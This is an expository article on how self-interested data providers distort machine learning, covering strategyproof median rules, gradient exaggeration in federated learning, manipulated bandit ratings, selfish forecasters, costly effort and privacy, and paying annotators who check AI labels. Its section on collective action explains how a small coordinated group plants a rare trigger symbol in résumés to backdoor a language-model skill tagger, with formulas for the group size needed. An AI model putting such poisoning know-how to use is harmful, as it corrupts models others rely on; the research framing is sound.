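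These rules increase the total distance surprisingly little. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2020) shows that in the plane, with an odd number of providers, the coordinate-wise median's total distance is always less than √2 times the minimum. *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in ℝᵈ* (Gravin and Jia, 2025) proves that the ratio is at most about 1.55 in any number of dimensions. Jia then showed that with at least three providers, no strategyproof rule that treats them alike has a better worst case. The error that bad data can cause still grows with √d, but so does the typical distance between clean points and their centre, so a large error can add little to the total distance.

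The choice of axes also affects the result. In an example from El-Mhamdi and colleagues, the coordinate-wise median of (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1) is (1, 1). If the learner rotates the axes by 45 degrees, the median becomes (1.5, 1.5) in the original coordinates.

A more serious problem is that the coordinate-wise median can fall outside the convex hull of the reports, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Suppose three departments decide how to divide a budget among three projects, and each wants to spend all of it on a different one. Their reports are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the median share for every project is 0 and none of the budget is spent. The geometric median gives each project a third. All three departments prefer this split because it is 0.82 from each of their targets instead of 1. The coordinate-wise median would also give this split if they all reported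 equal shares, so it is not group strategyproof in three dimensions.

In the plane, the coordinate-wise median of an odd number of reports always lies inside the convex hull of the reports. With an even number, it can fall outside. For example, if two providers report (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the learner takes the lower value on each axis, the result is (0, 0), which is outside the hull. Kim and Roush found that in three or more dimensions, no rule of the kind they studied can always avoid results that every provider would want to change.

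### Robust aggregation in federated learning

In federated learning, many clients train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a client uses its own data to compute a gradient and sends it to a server. The gradient is a list of changes to the model's parameters that would reduce the error on that client's data. The server combines the gradients and updates the model. Since a model may have millions of parameters, combining the gradients is a problem in many dimensions.

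*On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026) uses a standard definition of robustness for rules that combine clients' gradients. Whatever the other clients send, the squared distance between the combined gradient and the honest clients' average must be at most κ times the honest gradients' average squared distance from that average. Rules that satisfy this definition include the geometric median, the coordinate-wise trimmed mean and Krum, which picks a gradient close to many others. The geometric median and the trimmed mean can both be manipulated, so meeting the definition does not remove the incentive to lie. The bound is also loosest when honest clients differ most, which is when they have the strongest reasons to pull the model in different directions.

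Under plain averaging, the gain from manipulation has an exact formula. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (Chen and Wang, 2026) studies N participants who estimate a common mean by exchanging models with their neighbours. If one participant multiplies its gradients by a > 1, the distance between its final estimate and its own mean shrinks to N/(a + N − 1) of what it would otherwise be. If the five stores train a model this way and the store that needs 18 doubles its gradients, the result rises from 7 to 8.8. That store's squared error falls by 31 per cent, while the average across the five stores rises from 32 to 35.4.

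Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, show that even a client that isn't competing with others and cares only about its own accuracy can gain by exaggerating its gradients if its data differ from theirs. They designed payments that removed this incentive in every test on image and text tasks, including tests where the server combined gradients by a median.

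Taking the coordinate-wise median of gradients does not necessarily make such payments unnecessary. The proof that this rule is strategyproof assumes that each provider reports the result it wants. In training, a provider reports a gradient, which is a step from the current model rather than the final model it wants, so the guarantee does not automatically carry over.

*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a manipulability index, defined as the most a client can improve its measured performance by gaming, per unit of harm to the model's real usefulness. The index applies to a platform's whole policy, including what it measures, discloses, rewards and audits. No one seems to have ranked Krum, the trimmed mean and the geometric median in a comparable way, so a server operator can compare these rules by how well they withstand attacks but not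 by how much incentive they give ordinary clients to exaggerate.

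## How much harm does gaming do, compared with sabotage?

If head office sends each of the five stores the mean of their reports and the other four reports are honest, the manager who needs 6 can bring the mean to exactly 6 by reporting 1. This raises the total squared error from 160 to 165. A saboteur who reports 20 in the manager's place raises it to 199.2. Sabotage adds nearly eight times as much error as gaming because the saboteur gives the highest report that head office accepts instead of stopping once the result suits the store.

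### When all five managers play

If all five managers misreport, the Nash equilibrium reports are 0, 0, 0, 10 and 20, and the mean is again 6. The managers who need 2, 4 and 5 want a lower mean but cannot report less than 0, and the manager who needs 18 wants a higher one but cannot report more than 20. The manager who needs 6 gets that amount.

| Who misreports under the mean | Result | Total squared error |
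|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7 | 160 |
| The manager who needs 6 | 6 | 165 |
| A saboteur in that manager's place | 9.8 | 199.2 |
| All five managers | 6 | 165 |

Here the median has an error of 180 with honest reports, and the mean has a smaller error even when everyone lies. If head office switched to the median to stop the lying, its deliveries would get worse.

But the managers' reports are useless for any other purpose, such as deciding which store needs a bigger stockroom. A robust estimator doesn't help either, because the median of the five false reports is 0, and sending every store nothing would give a total squared error of 405. An analyst who knows that the managers are in equilibrium can infer only that three stores need 6 or less, one needs exactly 6 and one needs 6 or more.

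Moulin's rule with evenly spread phantoms also gives 6 when everyone is honest. The economists Renault and Trannoy proved that the two results always match when all providers are strategic. Hossain and Shah extend this to least-squares regression, with or without a convex penalty for complex functions. If reports must lie within a fixed range, these methods always have an equilibrium, every equilibrium leads to the same fit, and some strategyproof rule produces that fit from honest data.

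In principle, then, a learner could switch to the strategyproof rule and get honest reports with the same fit. This is easy when the learner is estimating a single number, because the phantoms are known. For regression, nobody has a formula for the matching rule, so the learner would have to collect honest reports and simulate the game on the providers' behalf. Hossain and Shah did this by letting each simulated provider switch to its best report in turn. The process quickly reached the equilibrium in their experiments, but they constructed a case in which it never finishes.

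The limits on reports prevent much of the harm from gaming. If head office accepted reports of up to 100, the manager who needs 18 would report 90, the others would report 0, and every store would get 18. The total squared error would be 765.

### Large ratios and small losses

The price of anarchy looks far worse in general than in this example. Hossain and Shah prove that when the learner estimates a single number by least squares, this worst-case ratio grows in proportion to the number of providers, even if only one of them is strategic.

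The proof uses a case like this one. Four stores need 20 and one needs 16. If every manager reports honestly, each store gets the mean, 19.2, and the total squared error is 12.8. If the manager who needs 16 reports 0, every store gets 16 and the error is 64, five times as high. A saboteur in that store would also report 0, because no other report does more harm.

The ratio is high mainly because the error under honest reporting is so small. The ratio equals 1 plus the squared shift in the result divided by the variance of the true needs, so it can be very large only when providers nearly agree. In the matching example with 100 stores, 99 need 20 and one needs 19.8. Gaming multiplies the error by 100, but no store's delivery is off by more than 0.2.

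The equilibrium also limits the size of the shift. Suppose the result is x and a fraction q of stores need more than x. They all report 20, so the mean of the reports is at least 20q, and q is at most x/20. The honest mean is highest if these stores need 20 and the rest need x, when it equals x + q(20 − x). This exceeds x by at most x(20 − x)/20, which is never more than 5. The same argument shows that the honest mean is at most 5 below x. Even if every manager lies, the equilibrium result therefore differs from the honest mean by at most a quarter of the permitted range, whereas five saboteurs could move the result to 0 or 20.

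In regression, the price of anarchy has no upper limit. Hossain and Shah show this with four providers whose labels must lie between 0 and 1, with features 0, 0.45, 0.55 and 1 and true labels 0, 0.455, 0.545 and 1. If all four report honestly, the least-squares line misses the middle two labels by only 0.005. But the middle two providers report 1 and 0 to remove that error, which tilts the line and puts its predictions for the outer two off by 0.054. The total squared error is then 101 times as high as under honest reporting. Moving the middle two features closer together raises this ratio without limit, but the errors at equilibrium shrink towards zero.

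On ordinary data the ratios are much smaller. In one of two housing data sets that Hossain and Shah tested, the squared error rose by 27 per cent when a tenth of the providers were strategic and doubled when all of them were. In the other, the increase was smaller, and when few providers were strategic, least squares at equilibrium had a lower squared error than the strategyproof rule that minimises absolute error. In simulations, the ratio fell quickly as the number of providers grew but rose with the number of features.

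These figures assume that providers know enough about one another to reach an equilibrium. Managers who guess wrongly about the others' reports could do either more damage or less.

### Does a bound against sabotage also cover gaming?

If at most a fraction ε of providers misreport, a contamination bound limits the damage whatever their motives. For example, if a tenth of providers misreport out of self-interest, they cannot shift the median of normally distributed data by more than 0.25 standard deviations, the most a saboteur could achieve. Ehrenberg and colleagues argue formally that, when opponents alter a classifier's inputs, defending against an adversary is the same as defending against the worst of all possible payoffs, so it also covers any particular payoff.

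This containment argument holds only if the share of false reports is capped, and strategic models usually have no such cap. For example, *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (Balcan and Beyhaghi, 2025) studies a case in which every loan applicant may have polished their application.

Balcan and Beyhaghi get around this by using the applicants' motive. In their model, an applicant changes features only if doing so leads to acceptance and costs less than acceptance is worth. So anyone the current rule rejects had no reason to change anything. Their algorithm asks human experts to label only some of the rejected applicants, whose features are genuine, and raises the threshold for acceptance to allow for manipulation by the rest. The number of labels it needs grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required, even if a small share of the labels are inconsistent with the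 best linear rule. The algorithm has to know what manipulation costs, and the proof assumes that applicants' true features are spread uniformly. It would fail against an applicant who altered features without caring about acceptance.

The cap can also fail because honest providers respond to dishonest ones. Suppose a warehouse has 100 shirts for ten stores that need 10 each, and it fills every request in the same proportion. If everyone is honest, each store gets 10. If one manager asks for 20, requests total 110, so that store gets 18.2 shirts and the others get 9.1. The other nine managers now have a reason to exaggerate. A learner who measured the share of false requests at the start would find 10 per cent, but the share could soon reach 100 per cent. A strategyproof rule prevents this spread.

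Even where the cap holds, the bound may be too loose to be useful. If head office uses the mean and one of five reports is false, it knows only that the error is at most 199.2. If it also knew that the false report came from a manager who wanted 6, it would know the error is 165.

### Sellers who inflate their own ratings

The gap between the two kinds of bound can be much wider when a learner chooses which data to collect next. In a bandit problem, the learner repeatedly picks one of K options, called arms, and sees only that arm's reward. Its regret is the reward it loses compared with always picking the best arm. A website that recommends restaurants and learns from diners' ratings faces this problem.

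A standard algorithm called UCB takes each arm's average reward so far, adds a bonus that is larger for arms it has seldom tried, and picks the arm with the highest total. On clean data, its regret grows only with ln T, where T is the number of rounds, but it is easy to sabotage. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, explain that such algorithms base most of their decisions on a short early phase. An opponent who lowers the best arm's first few rewards can make the algorithm abandon that arm, after which it collects too little data to discover the mistake. Total corruption of order ln T is enough to make regret grow in proportion to T.

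Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019), in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, replace the saboteur with self-interested arms. Each arm wants the learner to pick it as often as possible and can alter only its own rewards, up to a fixed budget. For example, a restaurant might give diners free dishes to get better ratings. The regret of UCB and two other common algorithms is at most of order B or K ln T, whichever is larger, where B is the total budget of all the arms. For a fixed number of arms, regret therefore stays of order ln T if B is of order ln T.

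Inflating ratings does less damage than sabotage because each visit uses up more of the manipulation budget. If a restaurant's meals are worth 0.1 less than the best restaurant's, it has to add about 0.1 to its average rating to compete. A budget of 100 therefore covers roughly 1,000 visits, and the diners lose about 100 in total. The learner also keeps collecting data on the inflated restaurant, so the false ratings have less and less effect on that restaurant's average. When a saboteur lowers the best restaurant's ratings, the learner stops collecting the data that would correct them.

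Assuming self-interest improves the regret bound only because it implies that the best arm has no reason to make itself look worse. Feng and colleagues prove their bound for any manipulation, rational or not, that doesn't lower the best arm's rewards. Assuming an equilibrium doesn't improve the bound further, at least for UCB. Each arm's best strategy against UCB is to use its whole manipulation budget the first time the learner picks it, and the resulting regret is of the same order as the bound.

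That protection disappears if sellers can alter one another's ratings. Lykouris and colleagues describe click fraud in which a bot repeatedly searches for terms that bring up an advertisement but never clicks on it. The advertisement appears unpopular, and a competitor's takes its place. The competitor acts out of self-interest, like the restaurant with the free dishes, but does the same damage as a saboteur. A platform therefore needs to know which ratings each seller can alter, as well as what sellers want.

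A site that can't rule out attacks on the best arm can use an algorithm that tolerates them. Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of a learner in parallel. The slower copies use only a random fraction of the rounds, which limits their exposure to corruption, and they can override the faster ones. Regret grows in proportion to the total corruption, which they prove is unavoidable for any algorithm that also does as well as possible on clean data. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) improved on their method, but Feng and colleagues calculate that when the budget is large, its bound is still worse than their own by a factor of K, the number of arms. For a site with 50 restaurants and a large budget for manipulation, knowing that nobody can sabotage the best one therefore improves the guarantee about fiftyfold.

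### Experts who want influence

Forecasters' self-interest can undermine a guarantee that holds against sabotage. In the standard problem of prediction with expert advice, several experts each give a probability for an event, such as an election win. The learner combines these probabilities, sees what happens, and gives less weight to experts who did badly. Over many rounds, a simple deterministic version of this method has at most about twice the loss of the best expert, and a randomised version has about the same loss as the best expert. Both guarantees hold for any predictions, even those of experts who want the learner to fail.

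*Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) assumes instead that experts want as much weight as possible. Suppose the learner scores them by absolute loss, and one expert thinks an event has a 49 per cent chance of happening. Reporting 49 per cent gives an expected loss of 0.4998, while reporting 0 gives 0.49, so the expert reports 0. If a second expert is certain that the event will happen, their combined opinion clearly favours it, but the learner receives a 0 and a 1, which is a tie.

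The standard guarantee still holds, but it measures the learner's loss against that of the best expert's reports. Roughgarden and Schrijvers instead use the loss of the best expert's beliefs, which the learner never sees. By that measure, the deterministic method can have at least four times the best expert's loss in the long run. They design a truthful method that lowers this to 2 + √2, or about 3.4, and a randomised one that lowers it to 2.62. They also prove that, under mild technical conditions, no method, truthful or not, can do as well as the best expert in the long run, although this is possible when experts are honest.

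The containment argument assumes that the good sources stay good. This holds in the bandit problem, where the best restaurant has no reason to hide its quality, but fails in forecasting, where the best forecaster distorts reports for the same reason as all the others.

The harm also depends on how the learner scores predictions. Under quadratic loss, an expert who thinks an event has a 49 per cent chance does best by reporting 49 per cent, so the standard methods already give experts no reason to misreport. Roughgarden and Schrijvers note, however, that the polling site FiveThirtyEight rated pollsters mainly by absolute loss.

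Quadratic loss is enough to keep experts truthful only if they care about their own weight and not about their share of the total. Suppose two experts start with equal weights, the learner reduces each weight by half the squared error, and one expert always reports 100 per cent. If the other believes the probability is 50 per cent and wants the largest expected share, its best report is about 51 per cent. The distortion is small in this example, but the method is no longer truthful.

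*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) solves the problem for experts who want the learner to select them as often as possible, now or in any later round. For each past round, the method picks one expert at random and gives it a penalty point with probability 1/2 + ℓ/4, where ℓ is that expert's loss in the round. The learner then follows the expert with the fewest points. An expert can improve its chances of selection only by lowering its own expected loss, which under quadratic loss means reporting honestly. The proof assumes that experts regard the rounds as independent.

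With N experts and T rounds, the method's total loss exceeds the best expert's by order √(TN), up to a logarithmic factor, so the average excess per round goes to zero as T grows. With honest experts, the excess is of order √(T ln N). For 100 experts, √N is nearly five times √(ln N). Komiyama and colleagues suspect that no truthful method can avoid the larger excess, but have not proved it.

### Collectives

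One person can hardly change a model trained on a large data set, so gaming it alone may achieve little. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) study what happens when a fraction α of a platform's users agree to change their data in the same way before the platform trains on it. Freelancers, for example, might all add the same unusual symbol to their résumés and claim the same skill. The platform's model would learn to associate the symbol with the skill, and would then predict that anyone who adds the symbol has the skill.

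How large the collective must be depends on how rare the symbol is. Suppose a share ξ of ordinary résumés already contains it. When the model sees the symbol, it chooses the label that has the most support in the training data. The collective supplies a share α of the data, all with the symbol and the chosen label, while everyone else supplies at most (1 − α)ξ with the symbol and some other label. If the model fits the data as well as possible, the collective's success rate is at least

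1 − ξ(1 − α)/α.

A collective of 1 per cent of users succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time when it uses a symbol that occurs in 0.1 per cent of ordinary résumés.

Hardt and colleagues tested this on almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform, using a language model that tags each résumé with skills. Altering fewer than 100 résumés was enough for near-perfect success. When members could change the text but not the labels, they needed to alter a few hundred.

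The technique is essentially a backdoor attack, and it escapes a contamination bound in the same way, because the altered résumés are few overall but make up nearly all of those with the symbol. Hardt and colleagues nevertheless call their approach "decidedly not adversarial", because the members pursue their own interests and do not want the platform to fail. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives examples of such interests, including more exposure for lesser-known artists on music-streaming services and higher prices for ride-hailing drivers.

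Group strategyproofness would prevent this, but ordinary language model training doesn't have that property. The practical obstacles for a collective are mostly organisational, since people may leave the effort to others or follow the instructions badly. *Sync or Sink* (2025) finds that mistakes in the labels harm a collective more than other mistakes, so a small group that coordinates well may achieve more than a large one that doesn't. Members also risk altering their data without effect. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) develops methods for a collective to estimate its influence before it acts.

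Differentially private training limits how much any one person's data can affect the model, usually by adding noise. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studies collectives under this kind of training, which can make it harder for them to succeed. So a platform that adopts it for users' privacy also gets some protection against organised users.

Several collectives may act on the same model at once. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, show that collectives using the same symbol help one another if they attach the same label to it and compete if they attach different labels. If one group with 1 per cent of the users and another with 0.6 per cent use the same symbol for different skills, the larger group has an advantage of only 0.4 percentage points, which ordinary résumés may outweigh. If the groups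 use two different rare symbols, both can succeed. Battiloro and colleagues also derive minimum success rates that a collective can calculate with only partial knowledge of the others. These minimums held for classifiers they trained on synthetic and US Census data.

Some users have no influence over the training data. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) proposes that they work together to alter the inputs they send to a trained model, which they can query but not inspect.

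### The cost of guessing the motive wrongly

If a learner assumes the wrong motive, it loses all the gains from knowing a motive and can do worse than if it had assumed the worst from the start. Ehrenberg and colleagues measured both the gain from assuming the right motive and the loss from assuming the wrong one. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are all animals or vehicles, while an opponent made small changes to the images. In one version, the opponent gained only by getting the classifier to mistake an animal for a vehicle or the reverse. They compared training against that opponent with training against an adversary who gains from any mistake.

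| Opponent in the test | Accuracy after training against the specific motive | Accuracy after training against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 79.8% |
| Opponent with that motive | 73.4% | 67.4% |
| Adversary | 33.4% | 45.5% |

A learner that trains against a guessed motive gains 6 points of accuracy if the guess is right and loses 12 if the opponent is an adversary instead. If the learner is sure to face one of these two opponents and cares only about average accuracy, it should train this way only when the chance of being right is more than about two in three. The case for doing so is stronger if there may be no opponent at all, because training against the specific motive also gives higher accuracy on unaltered images.

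Learners can hedge by training against the motive they expect and, for a fraction of the time, against other motives chosen at random. Ehrenberg and colleagues tested this in another experiment, in which each opponent had exactly one target label for each class. Even when that fraction was 80 per cent, a correct guess still gave better results than adversarial training. Hedging also reduced the damage from a wrong guess, but against the worst possible alternative it always did worse than adversarial training. A guess that was wrong in detail but right about the broad type of motive did much less damage.

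In a simpler example from forecasting, Roughgarden and Schrijvers mention that weather forecasters who serve the public may report a 25 per cent chance of rain when they believe it is 5 per cent, because people dislike unexpected rain. A learner who assumed that these forecasters cared about the weight it gives them could adopt quadratic loss and still receive the same inflated numbers, because the forecasters want to please the public, which the scoring rule doesn't affect.

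A learner who uses robust statistics has to guess how many providers will misreport, but not why. If the true share is 40 per cent instead of the 10 per cent the learner planned for, the median can shift about five times as far. The share who misreport depends partly on motives, because a rule that rewards lying gives more providers a reason to lie.

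## What changes when accurate data costs effort or privacy?

A data set can get worse without anyone lying. Suppose the managers of a chain's stores survey customers to estimate how many people in the country would buy a new coat. They all want the estimate to be accurate, so none has a reason to misreport. But surveying takes time, and each manager decides how much to do.

### Free-riding on a shared estimate

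The precision of a report is 1 divided by the variance of its random error. Suppose a manager spends effort λ²/2 to produce a report with precision λ. The learner combines all n reports into an estimate with variance 1/Λ, where Λ is their total precision. Each manager's loss is this variance plus their own effort.

When a manager slightly raises the precision λ of their report, their cost rises by λ per unit of precision, and the variance of the estimate falls by 1/Λ² per unit, where Λ is the total precision of all reports. In equilibrium the two are equal, so λ = 1/Λ². If all n managers choose the same precision, Λ = nλ and therefore λ³ = 1/n². Each report then has precision n^(−2/3), and the estimate has variance n^(−1/3). If the precision of each report didn't depend on the number of managers, the variance would be proportional to 1/n.

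| Managers | Precision of each report in equilibrium | Variance in equilibrium | Variance if managers minimised their total loss | Variance if every report had precision 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

With 1,000 managers, everyone would be better off if each chose a precision of 0.1. Each would lose about 0.005 to the extra effort, and the variance would fall by 0.09. But any one manager could then cut back and save effort while hardly changing the estimate.

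The result is worse if effort costs λ instead of λ²/2. An extra unit of precision then always costs 1 and is worth 1/Λ², where Λ is total precision, so managers stop when Λ reaches 1, and the variance stays at 1 however many managers there are. A linear cost is realistic because the precision of an average is proportional to the number of customers surveyed, and each customer may take equally long to survey.

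*Asymptotic Degradation of Linear Regression Estimates with Strategic Data Sources* (Roussillon, Gast and colleagues, 2022) proves that the same happens in linear regression. In the model, the learner uses generalised least squares, which gives more weight to more precise reports. If the cost of precision λ rises faster than linearly, the estimate is still consistent, but its error falls more slowly than usual. To halve the variance, the learner needs eight times as many providers if costs grow as λ² and 32 times as many if they grow as λ^1.5. If costs are linear, the estimate is no longer consistent, and providers whose features are of little use for the fit contribute nothing.

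A researcher planning a study who gets a variance of 1 from a single provider might expect ten providers to reduce it to 0.1, but in the example it takes 1,000.

Changing the weights on the reports doesn't solve the problem. Alexander Aitken proved in 1935 that generalised least squares has the lowest variance of any unbiased linear estimator when precisions are fixed. *Linear Regression from Strategic Data Sources* (2020) shows that this can fail when providers choose their precision, although it still holds if their costs differ only by a constant factor. Otherwise, the learner can do better by giving extra weight to providers whose effort responds most to it. But Roussillon and colleagues point out that this reduces the error by at most a constant factor, so the slower rate remains.

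### Why contamination bounds miss this

The theorems of robust statistics assume that most of the data come from a distribution that doesn't change as the sample grows. Here every report gets a little worse whenever another provider joins. If a good report must have a precision of 1, all 1,000 reports are bad and there is no clean majority, but if it is whatever an honest provider sends, the contamination fraction is zero. Under the second definition, the usual formula, σ²/n, gives the correct variance of 0.1, but only if the learner knows that σ² has risen from 1 to 100.

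Filtering doesn't help either, because all the reports are equally noisy and none stands out. A learner who knew that σ² should be 1 would notice the excess variance, but deleting the most distant reports would leave others that are just as imprecise.

Using the median does not help either, because it is less accurate than the mean when errors are normal. Providers would take slightly more care to make up for this, but the variance would still be 35 per cent higher than with the mean.

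### Paying for effort

The learner could pay for more precision. In the example with 1,000 managers and quadratic costs, raising each report's precision from 0.01 to 0.1 takes effort worth about 5 in total and reduces the managers' total loss by 90. Raising it to 1 takes effort worth 500 and reduces the loss by only 99, so restoring the full 1/n rate isn't worth the effort. Roussillon and colleagues note that a learner could reach any target rate with the right payments, but would need detailed knowledge of providers' costs and possibly an unlimited budget.

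The learner also can't see how much effort each provider made. *Distributed Estimation in the Presence of Strategic Data Sources* (Chen, Ghavidel and colleagues, 2019) explains why two simple payment schemes fail. With a flat fee, providers make no effort and send arbitrary numbers. If pay depends on the precision that providers claim, they claim high precision regardless of their effort.

Cai and colleagues solve this problem for workers who care only about money and effort. They compare each worker's report with a prediction from a model fitted only to the other workers' data, and pay

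c − d × (report − prediction)².

The expected squared gap is the variance of the worker's report plus the variance of the prediction. A worker can reduce only the first, and d determines how much the worker gains by doing so. The learner then sets c so that expected pay just covers the cost of the effort.

For example, suppose five workers estimate the same quantity, and a worker who makes effort e sends a report with variance 1/e. To get an effort of 4 from each, the learner sets d at 16 and c at 9. An extra unit of effort reduces the variance by 1/e², which raises the worker's expected pay by 16/e². This equals the unit's cost of 1 when e is 4. The worker's report then has a variance of 1/4 and the average of the other four has a variance of 1/16, so expected pay is 9 − 16 × (1/4 + 1/16), or 4.

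An effort of 4 is each worker's best choice whatever the others do. The learner's total cost, including estimation error, is also as low as if it could set workers' effort directly and pay only for that effort. Both guarantees depend on conditions.

- Workers must expect their colleagues to work. If the other four make an effort of only 1, the fifth should still choose 4, but expected pay falls to 1, and it would have been better not to take part.
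- Pay can be negative. If errors are normal, a worker who makes the right effort still owes the learner money about 18 per cent of the time.
- The learner must know how each worker's effort affects the variance.
- Errors must be independent and average zero. If all five workers paste in the same chatbot's answer, every gap is zero and each earns 9 for no effort.

Workers in this model choose only their effort and then report what they found. Chen, Ghavidel and colleagues also let workers misreport. The payments they design make effort and honesty a Nash equilibrium, which is a weaker guarantee.

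Free-riding can return when several learners hire the same workers. Each learner judges a worker's report against other workers' data, so it benefits from effort its rivals paid for. *Competitive Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources* (2019) proves that if the learners all use linear regression, no equilibrium is efficient.

### When the cost is privacy

Many providers give up privacy when they report accurate data. In *Truthful Linear Regression*, Cummings, Ioannidis and Ligett (2015) study a setting where the learner can verify people's features, for example from medical records, but not their answers to a survey question. People may lie in their answers to protect their privacy or to earn more.

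The learner protects people's data with differential privacy. Changing one person's data can multiply the probability of any published result by at most e^t, so a smaller t means more privacy. Cummings and colleagues assume that taking part costs each person at most c·t², where c measures how much that person cares about privacy. The learner adds noise to the fitted model and pays each person according to how well the prediction implied by their answer matches a prediction from everyone else's data.

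The limit does not cover a person's own payment, which only that person sees. If it did, the payment would hardly depend on that person's answer, and nobody would have a financial reason to tell the truth.

As the number of people grows, the model's error and the total payments both go to zero. For a simple average, the noise needed for privacy is of order 1/(nt), and the total privacy cost is of order nt². With 10,000 people and t at 0.001, the noise is about 0.1 and the total cost is about 0.01 times a typical c. With a million people and t at 0.00003, both are smaller.

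This depends on the cost being quadratic. If it were c·t, the total cost would be of order nt, and the learner could reduce it only by adding more noise. Cummings and colleagues argue that the quadratic bound holds for a broad class of natural cost functions. They acknowledge that total payments would no longer go to zero if dealing with each person had a fixed cost, as it usually does.

### People who will not sell

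Even if nobody can lie, the people who agree to provide data may differ from those who refuse. Suppose a learner wants the average answer to a sensitive question, with answers coded as −1 or +1. Of every 100 people, 80 would reveal their answer for $1, and their answers are evenly split. The other 20 want $10, and all of them would answer +1. The true average is 0.2, but a learner that offers $1 gets an average of 0, however many people it asks.

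When people refuse to answer, the effect is the same as an opponent deleting good data, so the error bounds from robust statistics apply only if the share who refuse is below ε, the fraction of corruption the method is designed to tolerate. In this example 20 per cent refuse, and the learner can't tell that from the data it has bought.

Effort has a similar effect. Chen, Ghavidel and colleagues describe research on Amazon which found that people with moderate opinions seldom write product reviews. Voluntary ratings often cluster at very good and very bad, while opinions collected in controlled experiments on the same products follow a bell curve.

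Offering everyone $10 would remove the bias but cost $1,000 per 100 people. A cheaper method goes back to a 2012 paper by Aaron Roth and Grant Schoenebeck. As *Prior-free Data Acquisition for Accurate Statistical Estimation* (2018) describes it, the learner buys data from people with high costs less often, but never with probability zero, and gives their data more weight. If it buys someone's data with probability A, it multiplies that person's answer by 1/A.

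This works only if people reveal their costs. In the example, the learner can let each person choose between selling for $2.80 and a one-in-five chance of selling for $10. Someone with a cost of $1 gains $1.80 on average either way and, we can assume, takes the sure sale. Someone with a cost of $10 would lose money on the sure sale, so they choose the one-in-five chance. Per 100 people, the learner buys 80 answers for $224 and about four more for about $40. It counts each of those four answers five times, which gives the correct average of 20/100, or 0.2.

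The weights add noise because a few answers count much more than the rest. But the menu costs so much less per person that, for the same budget, the variance is about half what it would be if the learner paid everyone $10.

*A Market for Unbiased Private Data* (2012) proposes a menu of this type that accounts for people's attitudes to risk. People who dislike risk will accept a smaller sure payment in place of the gamble, which further reduces the learner's costs. By contrast, according to the paper, an earlier method by Ghosh and Roth for estimating the share of people with some trait requires paying 95 per cent of the population to get within 8 percentage points of the true share two times in three.

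A learner with a small budget may get a more accurate estimate by accepting some bias. In the example, offering everyone $1 gives a squared bias of 0.04, but the variance is low because every dollar buys an answer. With less than about $90 to spend, this offer gives a more accurate estimate than the menu. *Prior-free Data Acquisition for Accurate Statistical Estimation* was an early study of this trade-off. But the learner has to guess how large the bias is.

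These menus assume that the learner can verify what it buys. *Optimal Data Acquisition for Statistical Estimation* (2017) states this assumption, and Cummings and colleagues note that most research on buying private data makes it. The menus also compensate only people who sell. *The Privacy Paradox and Optimal Bias-Variance Trade-offs in Data Acquisition* (2021) points out that a sale can expose people with correlated data, even if they never joined the platform. For example, a person who sells genetic data reveals something about their siblings.

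### Copying an AI assistant

Many annotators now start from a label suggested by an AI assistant and are supposed to correct it if it is wrong. Yin and colleagues study how to pay them when the learner can't see whether they checked the label. The assistant is wrong with probability p. An annotator who makes effort e, between 0 and 1, corrects an error with probability q(e) and otherwise submits the assistant's label. The final label is therefore correct with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)).

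Suppose q(e) = e, effort costs e²/2, and the learner pays R for each correct label. Extra effort helps only when the assistant is wrong, which happens with probability p, so each unit of effort earns Rp on average and the annotator chooses e = Rp. To get an effort of 0.8, the learner must set R to 0.8/p. If p is 1 per cent, the learner pays 80 per correct label for effort that costs the annotator 0.32. An annotator who made no effort would earn about 79 per label on average.

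| Assistant's error rate | Average pay per label, based on accuracy | Average bonus per label, based on planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.84 | 0.64 |
| 5% | 15.84 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 79.84 | 0.64 |
| 0.1% | 799.84 | 0.64 |

Yin and colleagues prove that pay linear in accuracy must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. The bound also applies to paying only for labels in a random spot check, because each reward must then be larger.

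The result generalises one by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they think firms' responses may include accepting occasional failures, delaying the adoption of better AI, and choosing a less reliable system because it keeps people alert. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* supports part of the theory with an online fact-checking experiment, in which people made less effort when they saw confident AI predictions.

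The cost is high partly because pay in the model can't be negative. When p is 1 per cent, a fine of 80 for each wrong label would provide the same incentive and cost a careful annotator only 0.16 per label on average. But annotators are unlikely to accept the risk of a fine 250 times the cost of their effort.

Yin and colleagues also prove that any payment based only on accuracy must grow without limit as p falls, at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p if annotators are risk-neutral. The proof requires a single payment rule to sustain effort at every value of p. A learner who adapts the rule to p can spread the cost over many labels. When p is 1 per cent, for example, a bonus of about 97.5 for a batch of 100 labels with no mistakes also produces an effort of 0.8, at a cost of about 0.80 per label.

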